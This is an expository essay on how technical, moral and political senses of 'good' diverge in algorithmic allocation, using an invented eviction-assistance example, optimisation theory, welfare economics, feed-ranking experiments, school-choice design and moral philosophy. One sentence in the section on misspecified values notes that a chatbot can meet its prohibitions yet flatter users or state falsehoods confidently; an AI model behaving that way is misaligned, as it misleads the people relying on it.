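# Technical, moral and political senses of "good", and whether algorithmic solutions displace other social goals

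## Technical, moral and political senses of "good"

Engineers, moral philosophers and political theorists use the word "good" for different things. An algorithm designer calls a solution good when it scores well on a criterion set in advance. Moral philosophers use the word for what benefits people or other beings, and for what it is right to do. Political theorists ask what a community may pursue together when its members disagree about what is beneficial or right.

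The differences matter in practice because public agencies use predictive systems to decide who gets scarce help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems in courts, hospitals, schools, employment offices and homelessness services. It argues that developers test most of them for predictive accuracy, and that nobody is accountable for better outcomes once an agency starts using them. There are two disputes about this work. One is whether success by a stated criterion can match what is morally and politically good. The other is whether work on problems that suit algorithms leaves less attention, money or support for reforms that do not.

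An invented example helps with both. A city has 1,000 families at risk of eviction and a support programme with 100 places. Each place provides some money towards unpaid rent and some of a caseworker's time. The city has to decide which 100 families should get one.

### Decisions, objectives, constraints and losses

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) explains that an optimisation problem consists of decisions, an objective function and constraints. The decisions are whatever the person solving the problem is free to vary. The city has 1,000 decisions, one for each family, each recorded as 1 if the family is offered a place and 0 if it is not. The objective function is the quantity they try to maximise or minimise. If officials give every family a number, v, for the value of offering it a place, the objective is the sum of v over the families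 on the list. A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet, however well it scores. Here, the list may hold at most 100 names.

The number of possible lists has 140 digits, but the problem is easy to solve by sorting the families by v and taking the top 100. If the council requires at least 40 places to go to families with small children, and the sorted list has only 31 of them, the best permitted list will have exactly 40. Laufer and colleagues regard this as typical. A developer who wants profit but must include some rent-stabilised flats in a new building will tend to include the minimum. More of the objective always counts as better, but more of a constrained quantity does not once the solution meets the constraint.

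The officials still need the v's. They cannot know which families will lose their homes, so they predict it from records of earlier families, and training a model to do this is an optimisation problem too. The developer chooses a loss, a number for how far the model's predictions fall from what really happened. The simplest case is a straight line:

predicted months without a home = m × (months of rent owed) + b

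The loss is the sum, over all past families, of the squared gap between the prediction and the true figure. Training means finding the m and b that minimize this sum. Larger models have far more than two adjustable numbers, and developers often use other losses, but the idea is the same. In a Stone Center article (2025), the economist Maximilian Kasy similarly defines AI in general as the building of automated decision systems "to maximize some measurable reward".

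So the city solves a training problem and then an allocation problem, and success at training does not guarantee success at allocation. A low loss means only that the model accurately predicts the column of data the developer picked. That column is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. Liu and colleagues give the example of American health programmes that offer extra care to patients with the highest predicted medical costs. The programmes are meant for the patients in greatest medical need, but hospitals collect much of their data for billing, so the records contain costs rather than need.

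### What the best list depends on

Let the 1,000 families fall into four groups. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Families | Chance of eviction without a place | Chance with a place | Months without a home if evicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job, relatives nearby | 100 | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| Landlord is emptying the building | 100 | 90% | 80% | 2 |
| Serious illness, nowhere to go | 100 | 40% | 30% | 10 |
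| Low risk | 700 | 10% | 5% | 1 |

If v is the chance of eviction, all 100 places go to the families whose landlord is emptying the building. The prediction is excellent, since 90 of these 100 families would lose their homes without help, but the places prevent only 10 evictions.

If v is hardship, meaning the number of months a family can expect to be without a home if nobody helps, the places go to the families with a serious illness. They can expect 4 months, compared with 1.8 for families in the emptied buildings and half a month for those who lost a job.

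If v is benefit, which families rank first depends on the unit. The job-loss families rank first if benefit is measured in evictions prevented, with 40 prevented. If it is measured in months of homelessness avoided, the families with an illness rank first again, because 100 places spare them 100 months and would spare the job-loss families only 40. Each list is the exact solution to its own problem, and no family on the job-loss list appears on either of the others.

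Real projects have chosen different outcomes to predict. Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Eviction Prediction*, predicted eviction itself and used the scores to plan outreach. In their simulation, caseworkers reached more eviction-prone properties in the same time than by working through neighbourhoods or buildings with recent evictions. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, worked on a problem very like the invented city's. They built a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that lists the 100 tenants facing eviction who are most likely to use homelessness services within a year. The county's monthly capacity was 100. They acknowledge that service use is a proxy for homelessness, because it misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas.

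The model predicted well. About 2% of tenants facing eviction in the county use homelessness services within a year, so a random list of 100 would contain about two of them. In a live test that did not affect the county's decisions, 22 of the 100 people on the model's list used them within a year. Only 12 of the 100 had received rental assistance under the existing process, which was roughly first come, first served. The test could not establish how many of the 22 would have kept their homes if the county had paid their rent, so the team planned a randomised trial to find out. County officials have since described a pattern much like the one in the table. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*, money often keeps families with children housed, while the people at highest risk are often entering the mental health crisis system and probably need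 other kinds of support.

Predicting risk and choosing whom to help are separate tasks, but *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) notes that researchers often treat them as one. Liu and colleagues express the difference in the notation of causal inference. Y(0) is the number of months a family will spend without a home if it gets no place, and Y(1) is the number if it gets one. A list by hardship ranks families by expected Y(0), while a list by benefit ranks them by expected Y(0) − Y(1). Nobody observes both numbers for the same family, so officials have to estimate the difference by comparing families who got help with similar families who did not.

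Comparing people who enrol in a programme with people who don't can mislead. In Los Angeles County, 2% of people who enrolled in a homelessness prevention programme ended up in shelters or on the streets, against 6% of eligible people who did not enrol. But those who enrolled were already less prone to psychiatric and legal crises, so the programme may not have caused the whole gap. LAist reports in *Fewer people on streets, in shelters after getting LA County homelessness prevention help* that a randomised trial will run until 2027.

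How much it matters whether an agency ranks people by risk or by benefit is partly an empirical question. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalysed five randomised trials, on subjects ranging from grants to poor families in India to class sizes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied a good deal in ways that risk did not explain. With accurate estimates of benefit, simulated by giving the model part of the outcome data in advance, ranking by benefit did substantially better than ranking by risk. But most of the trials had not collected enough information to produce estimates that accurate. An agency may therefore have a decent reason to rank by risk even if its aim is to maximise benefit.

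No version of the list changes the rents, the landlord's plans for the building or the number of places. In the invented city, about 250 families can expect eviction if nobody helps, and the list that prevents the most evictions lowers this to 210. The calculation treats rents only as facts about each family and the 100 places as a fixed limit. Officials could widen the problem to include choosing the number of places, with taxes as a cost, but somebody would have to decide to do so. Liu and colleagues remark that an agency might serve its overall goals better by finding more resources than by adjusting who receives the existing ones. In *High-Tech Homelessness* (American Scientist, 2018), Virginia Eubanks, a critic of automated welfare systems, similarly points out that better matching of people to homes on the Los Angeles housing register does not build any homes.

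### The three senses in the example

*Technical good* is success by a stated criterion. Once the city has fixed on evictions prevented, the job-loss list is technically better than any other, and people who agree about nothing else can check the arithmetic. (Philosophers also use the phrase differently. Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Varieties of Goodness*, gives the name "technical goodness" to being good at something, as a chess player or a carpenter is.)

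*Moral good* is what is good for people or other beings, or what it is right to do. Forty prevented evictions and 100 months of housing are both good for the families. Whether the city should prefer one or the other is a moral question that we can't answer from the table. Some moral considerations are also not about the amount of benefit. Some people think the family in the worst position has the strongest claim, even if help would do less for it. Others object to a caseworker using a tenant's mental health records for such a purpose at all.

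Institutions have long answered such questions in different ways. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2021) draws on the political theorist Jon Elster to describe rules that give a scarce place to the person in greatest need, the person who will be best off afterwards, or the person who will improve the most. In the invented city, the second rule would favour the low-risk families, 95% of whom would keep their homes with a place and 90% without one. Some selective public schools admit pupils on much the same basis, though it looks perverse for housing. Das holds that none of the rules is best everywhere. Transplant services commonly put sicker patients first even where treating healthier ones earlier might give better results overall, because a society in which the sickest could expect to be abandoned would be worse in another way.

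Data can narrow this kind of disagreement. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) used a cash transfer programme in Kenya to compare choosing the most deprived households with choosing those the money would help most. By standard measures of welfare, choosing on deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. A planner may have such preferences, and the data do not show that they are mistaken.

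*Political good* is what a community may justifiably pursue together when its members disagree about value. Some residents of the city want places to go to the neediest and some to whoever applied first. Others want the council to spend the money on building, or to lower taxes. Because they share a city, they need one policy. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the task in such cases is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover which moral principles are true. An older idea is the common good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* defines as the facilities and interests that members of a community have an obligation to care for because of their relationship to one another. Total welfare, by contrast, can be defined without mentioning any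 relationship.

The political sense of "good" includes legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it even if they dislike it. Suppose the council votes, after open hearings, to rank families by evictions prevented, and an official who thinks this heartless quietly switches the ranking to months without a home. Even if the new list is morally better and the official's arithmetic is correct, the residents who lost their places because of the switch still have a complaint.

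### Two separate questions

Whether the city can make the technical sense of "good" match the moral and political senses depends on the objective and the constraints. Officials need to be able to state what matters, measure it, and settle on it in a way that residents have reason to accept. Whether pursuing a technically good list leaves less for other goals depends on things outside the list, such as the budget for building, the council's agenda and the voters' patience.

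Whether the match succeeds doesn't determine whether it displaces other social goals, or vice versa. Suppose the residents agree on months without a home as the measure, the estimates are sound, and the list is as good as 100 places allow in all three senses. The council might pass a rent reform the same year, in which case the match succeeds and nothing is lost elsewhere. It might also drop the reform because the programme is doing so well. Now suppose the city ranks families by risk of eviction and gives places to families they help little. The council could still use the programme as an excuse to put off the reform, so the match fails and the reform is delayed too. But tenants' groups might instead take the 900 names without a place to the next council meeting and get the reform passed.

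The two questions also need different evidence. Arguments about value and studies of measurement bear on whether the senses of "good" match. A claim that one solution crowds out another, by causing it to get less support, money or attention, needs a comparison with what would have happened without the first solution.

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues hold in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) that formalisation, stating an aim precisely enough for a computer to act on it, can serve moral and political ends because it brings choices into the open where people can contest them. A contrary view is that technical and moral goodness differ in kind, so no refinement of a score could make it measure what is right. Kasy argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) that the real conflict is between people over who chooses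 the objective, and that those affected by the decisions should have a say in that choice.

In *"Good" isn't good enough*, Ben Green criticizes computer scientists for pursuing reform one small improvement at a time, without a developed account of what "good" means or where the steps lead. Gary Blasi, a lawyer and advocate for homeless people whom Eubanks interviewed, objected that the Los Angeles register had "drawn resources and attention from other aspects of the problem". Chris Ko, who designed the register, called it "necessary but not sufficient" and said the county also needed permanent sources of housing subsidy. Abebe and colleagues take seriously the worry that computing will substitute for deeper reform, but maintain that it can support such reform without replacing it.

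## The view that moral and political aims can be written as objectives

Many important decisions rest on vague standards. A social worker must act in the "best interests of the child", and an employer promises to hire the "most qualified applicant". Abebe and colleagues grant that such wording is useful. It lets people weigh facts that no rule could have anticipated, and legislators often choose broad words because no majority could agree on narrower ones. But individual officials must then decide what the words mean in each case. Outsiders can rarely see these choices, and personal bias has more room to influence them.

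Before a computer can rank job applicants, somebody has to define precisely what counts as good performance and which facts about an applicant the calculation may use. Once that definition is in writing, applicants and their advocates can read it, dispute it and demand a different one. This is the main argument for formalisation. Its supporters don't have to believe that morality is a formula, only that officials already trade one aim against another and would do it better if the trade-offs were public.

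### Weights, constraints and frontiers

In the invented city, the job-loss list prevents 40 evictions and avoids 40 months of homelessness, while the list of families with a serious illness prevents 10 and avoids 100. Officials who care about both results can combine them in a weighted sum:

value of a place = evictions prevented + λ × months of homelessness avoided

The weight λ (lambda) is the number of prevented evictions that the city treats as worth one month of housing. A place for a job-loss family is worth 0.4 + 0.4λ, and a place for a family with an illness is worth 0.1 + λ. The values are equal when λ is 0.5. Below 0.5, all 100 places go to the job-loss families, and above it, they all go to the families with an illness. An official who picks either list without doing this calculation has still acted as if λ were above or below 0.5.

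The weighted sum never favours a mixed list here, because at exactly 0.5 every mixture of the two groups scores the same. Officials who want a mixture can turn one of the aims into a constraint. Suppose the council requires the programme to avoid at least 70 months of homelessness, and asks for the list that prevents the most evictions on that condition. The answer is 50 places for each group. If the councillors don't know what number to require, analysts can repeat the calculation for several:

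| Months the programme must avoid | Places for job-loss families | Places for families with an illness | Evictions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 55 | 75 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 70 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 85 | 25 | 75 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

These lists lie on a frontier, so none of them can be improved on one aim without doing worse on the other. The list of families in the emptied buildings is well inside the frontier, with 10 evictions prevented and only 20 months avoided, so the council can discard it whatever value it gives λ. Along the frontier, the city gains two months of housing for each additional eviction it fails to prevent. Analysts can establish the size of this trade-off, but the councillors have to decide whether to accept it.

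The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth recommend this approach for fairness in Scientific American's *Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help*. Their example is a bank whose lending model rejects creditworthy black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones. The bank can retrain the model to make as few errors as possible on condition that it treats no racial group substantially worse than another. Overall error will generally rise, because the condition can rule out the most accurate model. To illustrate with invented figures, the most accurate model might get 10% of applicants wrong and have a gap of 12 percentage points between the groups. Limiting the gap to 4 points might raise the lowest possible error to 11%, and eliminating the gap might raise it to 14%. For every 1,000 applicants, the bank would then make 10 more mistakes to close the first 8 points and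 another 30 to close the last 4. More data on minority applicants may lower the error achievable at every size of gap, but the bank has to pay for it.

Kearns and Roth make a similar case about privacy, which computer scientists have defined mathematically. Under differential privacy, a statistical agency adds a small random number to each figure it publishes. Readers can still learn roughly how many people in a neighbourhood are poor, but nobody can be certain of any one person's income. More noise gives more privacy and less accuracy. The US Census Bureau adopted the method for its 2020 count, and users who wanted more accurate figures objected. Kearns and Roth expect many more such negotiations across society, but they say "executives, companies and scientists" will have to strike the balance and do not include the applicants.

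### Adding up welfare or protecting the worst off

Economists have long written rival ideas of the social good as formulas. Let u₁, u₂, … uₙ stand for the welfare of n people. A utilitarian planner tries to maximise the sum:

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

A planner who puts the worst-off first tries to maximise the smallest term:

min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

For the utilitarian, a gain of 10 to a comfortable person outweighs a gain of 9 to a desperate one. The other planner disregards gains to anyone else until the worst-off person's welfare has risen. A planner could also take a position in between, such as adding up the square roots of the u's, so that the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less.

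The two rules can give opposite advice even to officials who agree on every fact. Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020), in *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, modelled families who have a steady income but suffer random shocks, such as a medical bill or a delayed pay cheque. A family is in ruin if its reserves ever fall below zero. For a family that starts with no savings, the chance of this has a simple form:

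chance of ruin = s / c

Here c is the family's monthly income after ordinary expenses, and s is the average monthly cost of its shocks, which is their monthly frequency times their average size. The formula applies when c is larger than s; otherwise ruin is certain in the long run.

An official who wants to protect the worst-off family ranks families by s/c. An official who wants as few ruined families as possible has to ask how much an extra dollar reduces each family's risk. If a subsidy of x raises income to c + x, the risk becomes s/(c + x), and at x = 0 it falls at a rate of s/c² per dollar. That official therefore ranks families by s/c², which is the chance of ruin divided by income. Take three invented families and a budget of $50 a month:

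| Family | Income after expenses (c) | Average cost of shocks (s) | Chance of ruin | Chance with $50 more | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $800 | 80% | 76.2% | 3.8 points |
| B | $500 | $325 | 65% | 59.1% | 5.9 points |
| C | $200 | $100 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

An official who helps the worst-off first would pay the families in the order A, B, C, while one who minimises the number of ruined families would pay them in the order C, B, A. With a larger budget, the first official would pay A about $231 a month, enough to lower its risk to B's 65%, and then pay both. The second would pay C about $77 a month before giving B anything. Both officials want to protect families from ruin, and neither has made a mistake.

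An intermediate view is possible here too, because the model can weight each family's ruin differently. An official who minimises the weighted total will still put A first if they count A's ruin as more than 3.125 times as bad as C's.

The conflict depends on the facts as well as on values. In the table, the family with the most income also has the highest risk, because its shocks are so large. Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg prove that if ranking families by low income and by risk gives the same order, that order also minimises the number ruined. A city can check its own records to see whether it faces the conflict. It should not assume that any sensible ranking will do, because in the worst cases ranking by income or by risk falls short of the best allocation by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of families.

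Welfare functions can also include people who don't receive a benefit. A rent subsidy in a city where builders can't add homes will push up rents, including for families without the subsidy. *Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* (2026) includes these price changes in the planner's calculation. In its simplest case, whether everyone should get a subsidy or only some people should depends on how readily supply responds to price and how income is distributed. On this account, the choice between universal and targeted benefits, which people often argue about as a matter of principle, depends partly on things that can be measured.

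### Well-being as an objective for platforms

Social media companies already optimise on a very large scale, usually for clicks or time spent. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, proposes that they include measures of well-being in the objective. A company would identify the community its system affects and involve members in choosing a measure. It would judge its product managers by that measure, write the measure into the algorithm, or both. It would then check the results and revise the measure.

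Facebook and YouTube had tried parts of this, and both accepted a loss of engagement, at least for a while. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive changed the goal of its product teams from helping users find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". The company asked a panel of thousands of users what they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict their answers, and used the predictions to rank posts. A related change to its video service cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. YouTube began to use surveys of user satisfaction around 2015. It had also stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, which reduced watch time for the affected group by half a percent after three weeks. Within three months watch time had risen above its earlier level.

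Stray acknowledges that neither company reported consulting the people it meant to benefit or published an evaluation of the effect on their well-being. Both also aimed at individual satisfaction, which can rise while a community becomes more divided. He finds a better example of participation in a food charity, where researchers helped donors' representatives, drivers and local distributors build models of their own preferred trade-offs, such as between travel time and neighbourhood poverty. The system used each model to rank possible deliveries and combined the rankings by a vote.

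*A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* notes that three years after Facebook's change, the leaked Facebook Files still showed many harms to users. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* takes the company's successive metrics as evidence that engineers have little control over the outcome, since users adapt to whatever the algorithm rewards.

Randomised experiments test more clearly whether changing a ranking can affect anything that matters socially. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which a browser extension applied on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. The new rankings reduced affective polarisation, meaning hostility between supporters of different parties, without reducing engagement.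 The average effect was 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the experiment, calls the change small and also reports a small rise in social trust, but no effect on the survey questions that users answered inside their feeds. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports a more striking result from a smaller experiment, in which filtering hostile and antidemocratic posts out of X users' feeds changed their feelings towards the other party by about as much as Americans' feelings usually change in three years.

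So companies can write at least one social aim into a ranking and make some progress towards it, though perhaps not much. Some readers will dislike the idea of a company using metrics to manage their happiness. Stray argues in Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* that the optimisation is happening anyway, and that declining to evaluate or adjust it is also a mistake.

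### Six ways to neglect something

Laufer and colleagues regard optimisation as a powerful tool, but they identify six problems that its users are prone to neglect.

The first is misspecified values. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions because its model leaves those conditions out. A model can also include a value as a constraint when it should be the objective, or the reverse. A private bus company will maximise profit while providing the access to poor neighbourhoods that its contract requires, whereas a public agency can maximise access within a budget. Both take account of access and money, but they may run very different services. Making a value the objective is not always right either, since a car that only maximised safety would stay parked. A chatbot can likewise satisfy a long list of prohibitions and still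 flatter its users or state falsehoods with confidence.

Analysts may also draw the boundary of a decision too narrowly. If a transport authority chooses its carpool lanes first and sets its tolls afterwards, it will miss the effect of each on the other. The boundary can also be too narrow in time. Police who go where past records show crime will record more crime there, and will return because of the new records.

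Modelers also tend to assume a single decision-maker with a single goal. A company's directors may choose dividends as their objective, while a board with union representatives would have put more of the earnings into pay.

Measurement errors are especially harmful when someone optimises, because searching for the highest score tends to pick out options that were scored wrongly. The economist Harry Markowitz devised a method for choosing the best mix of investments. When investors tried it, it did worse than putting equal amounts into everything, because it favoured the assets whose returns they had estimated least accurately. Similarly, if the invented city's estimates of benefit were noisy, families whose benefit the officials had overestimated would be overrepresented at the top of the list.

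The fifth problem is that analysts often can't compute an exact solution, so they solve an easier version of the problem or accept an approximate answer. *Allocating Stimulus Checks in Times of Crisis* (2021) models people with financial ties to one another and shows that choosing the best set of payments is computationally intractable for a range of welfare objectives. In the income-shock model, Abebe and colleagues show that minimising the number of ruined families is also too hard to do exactly in general, but they supply a method that comes within a guaranteed margin of the best answer. Laufer and colleagues object to shortcuts without such a guarantee, especially when someone then calls the result optimal.

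Finally, an optimal decision isn't necessarily justified, though people treat the two words as if they meant the same thing. Any decision is optimal under some objective and set of constraints. A manager who has already decided to close an office can choose ones that make closing it the optimal solution.

Most of these are faults in particular models, and critics are more likely to find them if they can read the model. Retrofitting, in which an official writes the objective after making the decision, is a more serious problem for the formalisers. Their case relies on the written objective being the real reason for the decision, but critics of a retrofitted objective are disputing a pretext.

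### Honesty and justice in school choice

Even a well-made model built in good faith can draw attention away from the aim behind it. The economist Zoë Hitzig makes this argument in *The normative gap* (2019) about mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce a result the designer wants. Hitzig's example is the redesign of Boston's procedure for assigning children to public schools.

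Under the old procedure, each school first admitted pupils who had ranked it first, and those places were final. For example, Ana likes North School best and South School second, and has top priority at South. Ben has top priority at North and ranks it first, and Cal ranks South first. If Ana is honest, she loses North to Ben, finds that Cal has already taken South, and ends up at a school she likes less than either. She would have got into South if she had pretended it was her favourite. The economists recommended a procedure called deferred acceptance, in which every place is provisional until the end. Ana tries North, fails, applies to South and displaces Cal, who has lower priority there. She loses nothing by being honest, and economists call a procedure with this property strategy-proof.

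This is fairer, because families with the time and contacts to work out a clever ranking no longer have an advantage. But neither procedure adds a place at South or improves the third school. If Ana's priority comes from living near South, and only wealthier families can afford to live there, deferred acceptance will preserve that advantage.

Hitzig explains the problem using political philosophy's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theory is about what justice would require if people complied with its principles and circumstances were favourable, while non-ideal theory is about what to do in a society that is already unjust. Hitzig argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory into practice in places, such as Boston's schools, where problems of racial and distributive justice are far from solved. This leaves a gap between what the policymakers were trying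 to achieve and what the design achieves. The designers' criterion is precise and they can prove they have met it, so it is easy to treat it as the whole of fairness. Laufer and colleagues note that critics have called such applications "technologies of depoliticization".

The criterion may not fully achieve even its own aim, because families may not believe a proof that honesty is their best strategy. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, Vincent Meisner, Müge Süer and colleagues asked participants to rank imaginary schools under a rule that made honesty the best strategy. The researchers shifted some participants' beliefs about their place in the priority order. Those beliefs should have made no difference, but they significantly affected the rankings people submitted.

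### What unaided judgement hides

Formalisers reply that human judgement involves the same choices. A caseworker without a formula still favours some families over others, and a headteacher who admits pupils at discretion still applies some idea of fairness. Abebe and colleagues cite a proof that supports part of this reply. It concerns risk estimates that are well calibrated, meaning that of the people given a 30% risk, 30% go on to do the thing predicted. If two groups differ in how often they do it, such estimates must wrongly label people as high-risk or low-risk at different rates in the two groups. This is true of any method of estimating risk, including a judge's intuition.

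Writing the choice down can also expose a confusion that would otherwise stay hidden. At an American bail hearing, the legal question is whether the accused will flee or commit violence before trial. But some risk scores that courts use predict whether the accused will miss a court appearance, which people often do because they have no transport or got the date wrong. Critics could identify this mismatch because the scores had an explicit definition, whereas a judge might make the same mistake for years without anyone being able to show it.

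But a definition helps only if people can see it and are entitled to change it, and Abebe and colleagues concede that institutions may choose their objectives in private or settle for whatever data is cheapest. They also accept that people whose values are hard to quantify may reasonably object to involving a computer at all. And precision can undo an agreement that a community already has. A council that would vote unanimously to help "the families in greatest need" might split evenly over whether λ should be 0.4 or 0.6, and leave the city with no programme.

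## The view that technical and moral goodness differ in kind

Suppose the councillors do agree on a value for λ, and a developer builds a system that scores higher on the agreed measure than any other. Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that the city ought to use the system just because it is better by this measure. On their view, what makes something good depends on what kind of thing it is, so a system can be an excellent example of its kind without being good for anyone or right to use.

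### Good of its kind

Peter Geach begins *Good and Evil* (1956) by distinguishing predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive adjectives, such as "good". If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, then together you know that it is a red car. But you could not learn that it is a good car by one of you finding out that it is good and the other that it is a car. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is an animal but not a big animal.

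Geach concludes that a thing can only be a good or bad something, never simply good or bad, even if the speaker leaves the noun out. This doesn't make goodness a matter of taste. Geach compares "good" to "the square of". You can't get the square of every number by multiplying it by the same number, but each number has a definite square. Similarly, good knives and good stomachs have little in common, but anyone who knows what a knife is for can work out what a good one is like. We can even call somebody a good burglar without approving of burglary.

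*Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) quotes the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the test. If a good tennis player also plays chess, it doesn't follow that they are a good chess player. Similarly, a model may be a good predictor of eviction, and a city may use it to choose whom to help, but it doesn't follow that the model is a good way to choose. Geach applies the point to morality. A chess move is a human act, but a good chess move need not be a good human act. For example, it might be cruel to play it against a child who was about to win for the first time.

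Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Varieties of Goodness* gives the fullest list of the ways things can be good, including the instrumental goodness of a knife, the medical goodness of a heart or an eye, the usefulness of a plan, the pleasantness of a dinner, and skill, which von Wright calls technical goodness. He doubts that these share a common feature. But he also denies that "good" just happens to be one English word for several unrelated ideas, because the words for "good" in French, Russian and Greek have much the same range. Ylirisku and Arvola's *The varieties of good design* relates von Wright's list to six design traditions, including engineering, usability and sustainability design.

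Instrumental goodness is the closest to what a developer means by a good model. In the chapter *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, von Wright imagines a man carving meat who says that the sharper of two knives is better. The claim that sharper knives cut smoother slices is causal, and may be false for some materials. A smoother cut is better because of what the man wants. Sharpness is no particular virtue for someone cutting open the pages of a book. But once the purpose is fixed, the man's judgement is true or false. Similarly, when a developer says that more data made a model better, the data lowered the error, and lower error is better because the developer wanted it.

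Von Wright also distinguishes poor tools from bad ones. A hammer whose handle breaks easily is poor. One that drives nails efficiently but damages the wood might be called bad, because the fault is separate from how well it does its job. An allocation system that predicts inaccurately is poor in this sense, while one that predicts well but reveals tenants' illnesses to their landlords is bad, and making it more accurate would not fix that.

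### From benefit to moral goodness

Von Wright thinks moral goodness is not a separate form of goodness but has to be explained through one of the others, the beneficial, meaning whatever promotes the good, or welfare, of some being. *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, another chapter of the book, divides a judgement of benefit into two parts. One is causal, such as whether paying a family's rent arrears will keep it in its flat. The other is about value, such as whether staying there is part of what is good for the family. If the flat is damp and the family wanted help to move, the payment might prevent an eviction but do little good. In the *Preface*, von Wright describes a position that ties a person's good to that person's own needs and wants, whereas Aristotle tied it to human nature. On this view, if your neighbour sincerely resents what you did for them and its consequences, you have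 not benefited them.

In *Good and Action*, he first suggests that an act is morally good if it does good to at least one being and harms none, and morally bad if it harms at least one. This definition credits people who help by accident and blames people for harm they could not have foreseen, so he turns to intentions. An intention is morally good if the agent wants somebody's good for its own sake and foresees no harm to anyone. It is morally bad if the agent foresees harm to somebody. The act is morally good only if the intended good comes about, and morally bad only if the foreseen harm does. An employer who keeps servants healthy so that they will work harder has no morally good intention, however much the servants benefit.

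A formula for ranking families has no intentions, so on this account the moral assessment falls on the officials who use it. But the officials can foresee that some families will lose their homes whichever 100 they choose. Von Wright holds that if harm will follow whatever the agent does, including nothing, it is excusable to choose the lesser harm. Someone who can carry only one of two wounded men to safety should save one rather than neither. Choosing which one is harder, because the rescuer would have to compare the harms to the two men, and von Wright is not certain that such comparisons always make sense. A city that ranks families by benefit assumes that it can compare one family's benefit with another's.

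The rule also does not excuse harm that is unavoidable only because the agent insists on a particular end. If the council could pay for 200 places but prefers to lower taxes, it cannot defend itself by saying that it had only 100. Applied literally, this limit would condemn almost every public budget, since a government can nearly always spend less on something else. But it does draw attention to the number of places, which is a fixed input to the ranking.

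### From "scores higher" to "ought to be used"

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that "good" cannot mean the same as any ordinary property, such as being pleasant, because whatever property somebody proposes, we can sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good. This open question argument also applies to metrics. If "good" just meant "scores highest", asking whether the highest-scoring option is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

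This argument is about meaning, so the open question shows only that a high score does not make a system good by definition. Scoring highly and being good could still be the same property, just as water turned out to be H₂O even though people could once sensibly ask whether it was. A high score may also be excellent evidence that a system is good in some further sense.

Something more has to be true at each step from the score to the decision to use the system:

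| Claim | What it means | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| It scores higher | It made smaller errors on past records | The developer calculated the score correctly |
| It is a better predictor | It will make smaller errors about next year's families | Next year's families resemble earlier ones |
| It is a better way to choose | Its list will prevent more evictions | The families it ranks highest are the ones a place helps most |
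| It is better for people | Families will fare better overall | Staying put is good for them, and gains to some can outweigh losses to others |
| The city ought to use it | Using it is right | It wrongs nobody, and the city has no better option |

In the invented city, the list of families in the emptied buildings predicts who will be evicted much better than the job-loss list does, but it is a much worse way to choose whom to help, because using it prevents far fewer evictions.

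Von Wright's distinction between two kinds of test explains why the change is easy to miss. Some tests are criteria, so doing well on them is part of what being good at the activity means. Regularly beating an opponent at chess is close to being a criterion. Other tests only reveal symptoms. Brilliant results at medical school suggest that someone will be a good doctor but don't prove it. A score on past records is a criterion of accuracy on those records, and at most a symptom of everything lower in the table. The move from "optimal" to "justified" that Laufer and colleagues criticise treats the symptom as a criterion.

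Thomson is most concerned with the last step, from "better" to "ought". In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson (1999) first explains why this step is attractive. If Alfred presses a doorbell, the world goes differently than if he dances a jig, so it seems that whether he ought to press it must depend on which way would be better. Thomson calls this view, consequentialism, "deeply satisfying" before arguing against it.

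Her objection is that we don't know what "better" means here. If my team beats yours in the final, I say "That's good" and you say "That's bad", and it is hard to see how either of us could be right about whether the result was just plain good. Serious cases are no easier. If Alfred shoots at Bertha and misses, her survival looks like a good event until we learn that she was trying to murder him and now succeeds. Her survival was certainly good for her and bad for Alfred, but it is much less clear whether it was simply good.

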